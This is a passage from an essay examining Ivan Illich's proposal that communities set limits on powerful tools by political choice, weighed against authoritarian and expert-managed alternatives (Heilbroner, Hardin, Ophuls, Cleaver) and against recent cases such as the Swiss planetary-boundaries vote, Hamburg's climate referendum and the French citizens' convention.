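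Goldsmith's group is a better target. In January 1972 it published *Blueprint for Survival*, a detailed programme of change, which Commoner called a step back to fascism because someone would have to police the changes. Commoner, one of the two men Illich criticised for a narrow view of the crisis, therefore shared Illich's fear about how others would solve it. When Oltmans put the accusation to Goldsmith, he answered that authoritarianism grows with instability and that the *Blueprint* was meant to minimise instability. He also said that if what ecology requires is politically unacceptable, the standards of political acceptability have to change. But he thought public opinion had to change first, and he wanted the ecological movement to stand in elections.

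### Heilbroner, Hardin and Ophuls

Some writers of the time accepted strong authority, most bluntly the economist Robert Heilbroner. In *An Inquiry into the Human Prospect* (1974), he expected environmental limits to set off struggles over scarce goods. According to EBSCO's *Heilbroner Predicts Growth Limits*, he thought people would seek security in obedience and in loyalty to their own group, and that only governments able to rally obedience might get them through. Heilbroner took no pleasure in this. Kirkus Reviews, in its review *An Inquiry into the Human Prospect* (1974), objected that the guardians of society he addressed might feel less pain than he did about his conclusions and do more mischief with them, an objection that resembles Illich's remark about the pawn.

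Heilbroner's model was China. In his reply in The New York Review of Books, he called it the form of government that could stop population growth and transform society, but he insisted that this meant losing political and intellectual freedom. He thought the loss would be very great for a Western intellectual like himself and much smaller for people who had never had such freedoms. Illich admired the same country for nearly the opposite reason. He praised its "barefoot doctors", villagers who practised basic medicine after short courses, and named Mao's China as the one possible exception to his rule that no existing government could rebuild society along convivial lines. In his passages on China, he mentions no loss of freedom, which is a serious gap because his best example of a large institution turned upside down came from a one-party state.

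Hardin is harder to classify. Hardin (1968) argued in *The Tragedy of the Commons* that people who share a resource freely will ruin it, since each gains from taking more and everyone shares the loss. He thought appeals to conscience would not help, so he wanted coercion, but only "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon by the majority of the people affected", as with taxes or laws against robbery. He also saw a danger in the officials who apply such laws, and called for corrective feedbacks to keep them honest. A mutually agreed rule could be a politically chosen limit in Illich's sense. In the Econlib entry, Hardin gives the old English example of "stinting", a custom that allowed each herdsman a fixed number of animals on the common pasture. The two men differ more over what to restrict, since Hardin would limit what each person takes, while Illich would begin with tools so powerful that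 they leave people little choice.

Ophuls is the most awkward of the three for Illich, who thanks him by name for his help in the 1972 seminar. Ophuls had been an American diplomat before he took a doctorate at Yale on the politics of the environmental crisis. In his interview with McNamara, he borrowed Plato's image of society as a ship on a dangerous voyage, which needs the most competent pilot, and Aristotle's image of it as a dinner at which the guests judge the cook. Ophuls expected scarcity to make society more like the ship, and therefore more authoritarian and less democratic.

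Ophuls thought that abundance through technology would have the same effect. If breeder reactors solved the energy problem, a "priesthood" of nuclear engineers would have to guard them and their waste for longer than any state has lasted, and ordinary people could not make decisions about them. This is close to Illich's claim that very powerful tools escape political control whoever owns them. Ophuls also recognized Illich's alternative, that people might prefer to walk and keep the power to decide, but he thought it at least as likely that they would keep their affluence and give up some of their autonomy. His forecast of about a thousand breeder reactors along the American coasts by 1999 was badly wrong, so the need for such guardians largely never arose.

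### Is there time to choose?

Heilbroner and Ophuls argue, against someone like Illich, that voluntary restraint will come too late. They did not prefer obedience to freedom. Ophuls wanted people to discipline themselves and said that almost everything they cherished could survive if they decided at once, but he gave them about ten years and did not believe Americans would manage it. World3 supports part of this argument, since waiting from 1975 to 2000 makes the stabilised run fail. Illich was hardly more hopeful. He thought people were highly unlikely to accept several limits without a catastrophe, and he placed his hopes in what they might do when one came.

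Authority is not justified just because voluntary restraint comes late, since authorities may also act late, or act quickly and get it wrong. Olson argued that planning for an uncertain future has to be experimental and correct itself as people learn, and that a regime that treats its leader's ideas as infallible cannot do this. Heilbroner answered that he had nothing to add but his "devout hopes" and his "stubborn skepticism". He doubted that any industrial country could form the necessary consensus, but he did not show that an authoritarian government would use its power better. Neither he nor Illich had much evidence about how societies behave under such pressure, and they disagreed largely about which risk was worse.

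The ordinary arrangement, in which experts report and the public decides, falls between expert rule and purely voluntary restraint. Illich partly accepts it. He writes that science can clarify the dimensions of the human realm and that measurements may suggest that an undertaking threatens one of the balances, but that only the informed judgement of a majority can then set the limit. Under a proposal by the economist Herman Daly, which Ophuls described to McNamara, the government would decide each year how much energy and material it was ecologically advisable to use and auction that quantity to the highest bidders. If officials alone set the total, it would be a managed limit, but a legislature could instead vote on the total after hearing the scientists. Illich would still have objected to an auction that lets the rich buy the most power.

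The arrangement gives experts more influence than Illich allows for. He trusted the "everyday evidence" of prudent people, which is often good evidence about traffic or funerals, but nobody can taste DDT in a fish. Illich himself says that people usually discover a radical monopoly only when it is too late. When harms are slow or invisible, somebody has to decide what to measure before people can vote on limits, and that choice shapes which limits they will consider.

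## Setting limits by political choice

Illich's alternative to expert rule is mainly a procedure. He never lists the steps in one place, but in *Tools for Conviviality* they follow a rough order. People find out where a tool does harm, argue about it in plain language, take their case to courts and legislatures, and agree on a limit. He had strong views about some limits, such as holding traffic to bicycle speed, but he wanted each community to decide them this way.

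### Counterfoil research and plain language

Illich called the first step counterfoil research, which would show the public where tools become harmful and whom they hurt. He thought nearly all existing research served either to improve products or to protect people so they could keep consuming. Counterfoil research would look for early signs that a tool is becoming destructive and help design tools that leave people freer. It compares a tool's scale with that of the group using it. A workshop, a city and a state each have typical distances, time spans and amounts of energy, and Illich thought a tool that needs far more than these disrupts the group.

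The findings also have to reach the people concerned. Someone who walks to work and someone who runs a corner shop may have little in common, but research might show both what they stand to lose from a new motorway. Illich hoped that groups with conflicting interests would discover in this way that they were losing the same freedom.

Illich did not want a new profession to do this work. In *Illich as Revolutionary*, Cayley describes Illich's later interest in "research by people", which individuals and tiny groups did with little or no money to improve how they lived. One of Cayley's examples is *Growing Without Schooling*, a journal founded in 1977 in which families who had given up school shared their experiences. Lay research works better for schooling and childbirth, where people can see the results for themselves, than for slow or invisible harms. The researchers Illich admired chose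 their own questions, but they still relied on experts because they used professional findings when these helped.

People then have to discuss the results in ordinary language, which Illich thought industry had damaged. They had begun to say "I need transportation" instead of "I want to walk", and "I want to get an education" instead of "I want to learn". In his view, these nouns turned activities into products and politics into a contest over shares of them, whereas people who claim the right to walk need not gain at each other's expense.

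The grammar proves little on its own, since someone who says "I need transportation" can still vote for a speed limit. But in *The Right to Useful Unemployment*, a postscript to the earlier book, Illich (1979) gives an example in which the wording of a right mattered. Venezuela gave every citizen a legal right to "housing", meaning a finished product. Three-quarters of families found that their self-built homes now counted as hovels, and nobody could legally start a house without an approved architect's plan. A right to build would have served these families better.

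### Why Illich relied on the law

Illich turned next to the law, even though he thought courts and legislatures had come to serve industrial growth. By his account, judges favoured corporations, and plaintiffs mostly asked for a larger share of what institutions produced. But he distinguished the content of laws from the procedure for making them. He thought this procedure could serve opposing purposes, just as people can use English to advertise cars or to argue against them. He noted that nothing in most constitutions stops a legislature from capping productivity, privilege or professional monopoly.

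His example was the Anglo-American common law, which he valued for its continuity and its adversary procedure. A court compares a case with earlier ones, and its decision then guides later courts, so people can change the rules without starting over. In adversary procedure, two parties argue before somebody who has no stake in the result. To hear a case, the court needs a person with a complaint and an opponent who has to answer it, but no theory of the good life. A citizen and a corporation also meet there as equals, at least formally.

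In the postscript, Illich explained where experts fit in. A gunmaker testifying in court used to let jurors see for themselves which barrel a bullet had come from. Modern professionals, Illich wrote, mostly give an opinion that the jury has to take on trust. He welcomed the first kind of evidence and wanted to exclude the second. That would keep out much of what courts need to know about environmental harm, because nobody can demonstrate a climate model to a jury on the spot.

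Illich anticipated several objections. Not everyone can be a lawyer, so he suggested more mediation and arbitration, and said legal experts need not have a law degree. Lawsuits are slow and expensive, and he agreed that more of them between individuals would do no good. He wanted them for citizens who oppose a corporation or state agency over a specific harm. He admitted such citizens would probably lose, but thought they could still use the drama of the courtroom to make their point.

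The Marxist economist Harry Cleaver, in *Industrialism or Capitalism?* (1987), rejects Illich's separation of the law's form from its content. He argues that Illich would never say people could keep the structure of a multinational company and simply give it better aims, because that structure exists to command them. Cleaver sees no reason to treat the law differently. He notes that capitalism kept some feudal procedures but reshaped the law as a whole to suit property and labour, so he expects a new society to need new procedures. He calls Illich's position "pure assertion" because Illich's book offers no evidence that it can work.

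Later events give Illich some support. In 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court upheld an order that the campaign group Urgenda had won on behalf of nearly 900 citizens. The order required the state to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 25 per cent from their 1990 level by the end of 2020. An ordinary court had used existing law to impose a limit on its own government. But the judges took the figure from climate science, and the order restricted emissions without addressing the tools that cause them.

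### Prohibitions, majorities and the wider world

The limit people finally agree on is a prohibition. Illich called for "negative design criteria", which state what tools may not do and leave the rest open. For example, a town might set a maximum speed for vehicles without deciding how anyone should travel. Cleaver likes this part of the argument because it leaves room for many ways of life. Illich wanted a limit to stay fairly constant for a long time, even if the coalition behind it soon broke up.

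The procedure doesn't work well when most people like the tool. Illich says only the informed judgement of a majority can set a limit, but he also says people need protection from radical monopoly "even if the majority is now sold on the professional's services". The two statements are consistent if the protection works like a constitutional right, and he does want anyone who feels threatened by compulsory consumption to be able to claim it. A majority could then keep using undertakers as long as it let other families bury their own dead.

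This doesn't work for cars. Permission to walk is of little use in Los Angeles unless the city also restricts drivers, and most voters drive, so the monopoly continues unless a court overrules them. Illich seems to have accepted that it would continue for a while, since he wrote that a radical monopoly ends only when the public realises it would be better off ending it than keeping it.

Global problems are harder still. According to C4SS's *The Thought of Ivan Illich*, an analysis from an anarchist think tank, Illich used "political" to mean the kind of deliberative democracy that Murray Bookchin proposed, in which citizens' assemblies run their own towns. An assembly can slow traffic in its own town but can't keep out carbon dioxide from traffic elsewhere. Illich foresaw "world-wide proscriptions" that large communities would negotiate through law, and he accepted that this would require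 some experts. He does not say who would enforce the proscriptions on a community that refused.

### Coalitions and the expected crash

Illich did not expect people to vote for an end to growth. He thought no majority could form for or against something that was not yet a political issue, and that the supposed majority in favour of growth was a myth. He imagined an ecologist who flies to a conference on pollution, an economist who tries to create jobs, and a slum-dweller in Detroit who buys a colour television on credit. All three consume, but this gives them no common interest to vote for.

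A limit would win support from people who wanted it for different reasons. Illich's example is schooling, where childless people resent the school tax, some parents prefer church schools, and others object to compulsory schooling altogether. Together they could outvote the school system's defenders, though they would never form a party. Illich thought such a vote would only trim the schools in ordinary times and leave the remainder more secure, but could do much more during a crisis of industry as a whole. He did not want an antigrowth party to lead, because it would take power and manage the crisis, and he thought management would make the catastrophe irreversible.

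He expected that crisis soon. Several large institutions would pass their second watersheds at about the same time, and some unforeseen event, like the Wall Street crash of 1929, would make their failure obvious. People would lose confidence in them almost overnight, as many had in the Roman Church during the Reformation. Those in control would then need new allies, much as American business had to share some power with organised labour in the Depression. Whether people chose limits or submitted to a dictatorship would depend on whether some groups had already worked out what they wanted and could explain it clearly.

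Cleaver reads this as a call for an articulate elite, with some justification. Illich says he does not mean a party, a church or a new kind of expert, but he also writes that people's response will depend partly on "new élites" who can interpret events. Unlike the managers Illich feared, these elites would persuade rather than govern. Still, Cleaver is right that Illich has almost no strategy beyond analysis, clear language and legal procedure. Illich overlooks the workers, peasants and housewives who were already struggling for a different life.

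Cleaver thinks Illich missed these people because he blamed industry when he should have blamed capitalism, which Cleaver defines as a system that subordinates life to endless work. Sharecroppers in the American South used simple tools, but debt still forced them to work for somebody else, so a ban on large machines would not have freed them. He also argues that employers introduced machines largely to control workers, which helps explain the spread of the tools Illich disliked. Illich would reply that socialist countries built the same schools and hospitals. Cleaver calls those countries state capitalist, so the disagreement is partly about what counts as capitalism. Cleaver's account is more useful for predicting who will fight a limit, since companies defend the tools they profit from. But a society without capitalism would still have to decide where to set limits, such as how fast traffic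 may go.

### What happened instead

The crash that Illich described did not come. The closest event was the oil crisis that began in October 1973, the year the book appeared, when Arab oil producers cut supplies and the price of oil roughly quadrupled. Several European governments banned Sunday driving for a time, and the United States adopted a national speed limit of 55 miles per hour. People accepted limits quickly in an emergency, much as Illich expected. But governments had imposed these limits to save fuel, and they also looked for more oil and built nuclear power stations. Congress repealed the speed limit in 1995. Illich could say that this was a crisis within industrial society and not yet the crisis of the industrial system itself. But he gives no way of telling the two apart beforehand, which makes his theory very hard to prove wrong.

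His forecast that starvation would worsen by 1985 was mostly wrong. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization estimates that the share of people in developing countries who did not get enough to eat fell from roughly a third around 1970 to roughly a quarter around 1980, though their number fell much less. The Ethiopian famine of 1983–1985 killed hundreds of thousands of people, but war and government policy were major causes, and it was not part of a worldwide rise in hunger.

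By the time of the postscript, Illich had come to describe the crisis as a choice that people already faced. He also thought that the major institutions had lost much of their technical credibility but gained ritual power, by which he meant the power to keep people believing in their promises. This is awkward for his earlier theory, because the institutions had survived the loss of confidence. He placed more hope in small groups of citizens who had stopped deferring to experts. He no longer saw China as a model, since by 1977 it was boasting in its propaganda of how much education and health care its industry could deliver.

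Illich had also turned against the Club of Rome, whose members he had praised to Oltmans. He now called it a disabling illusion to look to experts for limits to growth. He wrote that Fiat, Volkswagen and Ford were paying experts to identify what industry ought not to make, "in order to strengthen the industrial system". The Volkswagen Foundation did pay for the MIT study, but it is legally separate from the carmaker, which would have had little reason to fund a call to stop industrial growth.

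### Three recent tests

In February 2025 Swiss voters rejected a Young Greens proposal to keep the economy within planetary boundaries, with about 70 per cent voting no on a turnout of about 38 per cent. These boundaries are limits that Johan Rockström and other scientists proposed in 2009 for nine processes that keep the earth stable, including the climate. Switzerland would have had ten years to bring the damage from its consumption within its share of those limits, based on its population. The majority rejected a very broad limit whose level scientists would calculate and whose cost nobody could state. The result does not show whether they would also have rejected slower roads, and Illich himself thought a majority against growth in the abstract was impossible.

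Hamburg's voters made a more definite choice in October 2025, when they passed a climate referendum that moved the city's deadline for climate neutrality from 2045 to 2040 and set binding yearly limits on emissions. The proposal won about 53 per cent of the vote on a turnout of about 44 per cent. This counts somewhat against Illich's view that people would hardly accept limits without a catastrophe, although he meant several limits at once and this was only one. The voters left most of the measures to the government, so nobody yet knows whether they will accept restrictions on their own cars or heating.

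The French citizens' convention on the climate came closest to Illich's procedure. Its 150 members, chosen by lot, met between October 2019 and June 2020 to find fair ways of cutting emissions by at least 40 per cent from 1990 levels by 2030. They questioned experts and made 149 proposals. One would have lowered the motorway speed limit from 130 to 110 kilometres per hour, and about 60 per cent of the members who voted supported it. President Emmanuel Macron rejected this proposal and two others.

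Lay people who had heard the evidence were therefore willing to limit the speed of a tool, although 110 kilometres per hour is more than four times Illich's figure. But they did so to cut emissions, and the government had set the emissions target before they met. Polls at the time also found that most of the French public opposed the lower limit, so 150 people who had spent months on the subject were a poor guide to what everyone else would accept. The convention could also only make recommendations, whereas Illich wanted lay people to make binding decisions.

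### Self-limitation after Illich

The philosopher André Gorz, who helped make Illich known in France, contrasted managed and chosen limits in a 1993 essay on political ecology. Under what he called expertocracy, the state has scientists work out what nature can bear and then imposes those limits through taxes, permits and bans. Gorz preferred self-limitation, which he called "the only non-authoritarian, democratic way towards an eco-compatible industrial civilization" (quoted in the encyclopedia article *Collective self-limitation*). Because people cannot decide how much is enough for them while their jobs fix how long they work, he wanted shorter hours and a guaranteed income. This proposal answers part of Cleaver's criticism because it begins with imposed work. Public support may be hard to win, however, since the French convention voted down a 28-hour week.

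Giorgos Kallis, an ecological economist, argues in *Limits* (2019) that limits depend on what people want and don't simply exist in nature. He reads Thomas Malthus, usually remembered as the prophet of limits, as a defender of growth who assumed that human wants are endless and that nature could therefore never satisfy them. Kallis would rather people limited their wants, partly because he thinks they would be freer. He avoids a weakness in Illich, who kept asserting that natural scales exist. But the oceans grow more acidic whatever people want, and a society has to know about such physical changes to choose its limits sensibly.

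Samerski remains closer to Illich. According to *What to limit, and how and why*, No Tech Magazine's summary of her article, she would limit technology before the economy, and she includes computers and social technologies such as schooling. She warns that degrowth, the movement for a smaller economy, could become another way of managing scarce resources. In her view, neither experts nor ecological indices can define a meaningful limit. That seems too strict, since it would cast doubt even on the emissions limits that Hamburg's voters approved.

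In *From planetary to societal boundaries*, Brand, Muraca and colleagues (2021) try to connect physical and political limits. They value planetary boundaries as a warning but find the framework too technocratic about the social causes of the damage. They propose "societal boundaries", thresholds that societies set for themselves so that everyone can live well. Scientists would help to define these alongside other people, in a process that involves open conflict over values. The proposal is guided by social freedom, "the right not to live at others' expense". Illich similarly held that a person's freedom ended where it reduced another's equal freedom. Brand and colleagues extend this principle to future generations and other species. It gives a community a reason to care about its emissions, but no way to make its neighbours do the same.

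Their account of planetary boundaries also weakens Illich's prediction that experts would set limits just short of disaster. Rockström's group deliberately placed the boundaries at a cautious distance from the danger and acknowledged that this involved value judgements. Even so, researchers pay far more attention to limits of this kind. Allain, Berard-Chenu and colleagues (2026), in *“Limits” at the human–nature interface*, write that planetary boundaries, tipping points and similar ideas have overshadowed other ways of thinking about limits.

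In 2022, the political sociologist Ingolfur Blühdorn argued in reply to Brand and colleagues that many people in rich countries now understand freedom as freedom from limits, so giving them more say may not lead to more restraint. The Swiss vote fits his view better than the Hamburg vote does.
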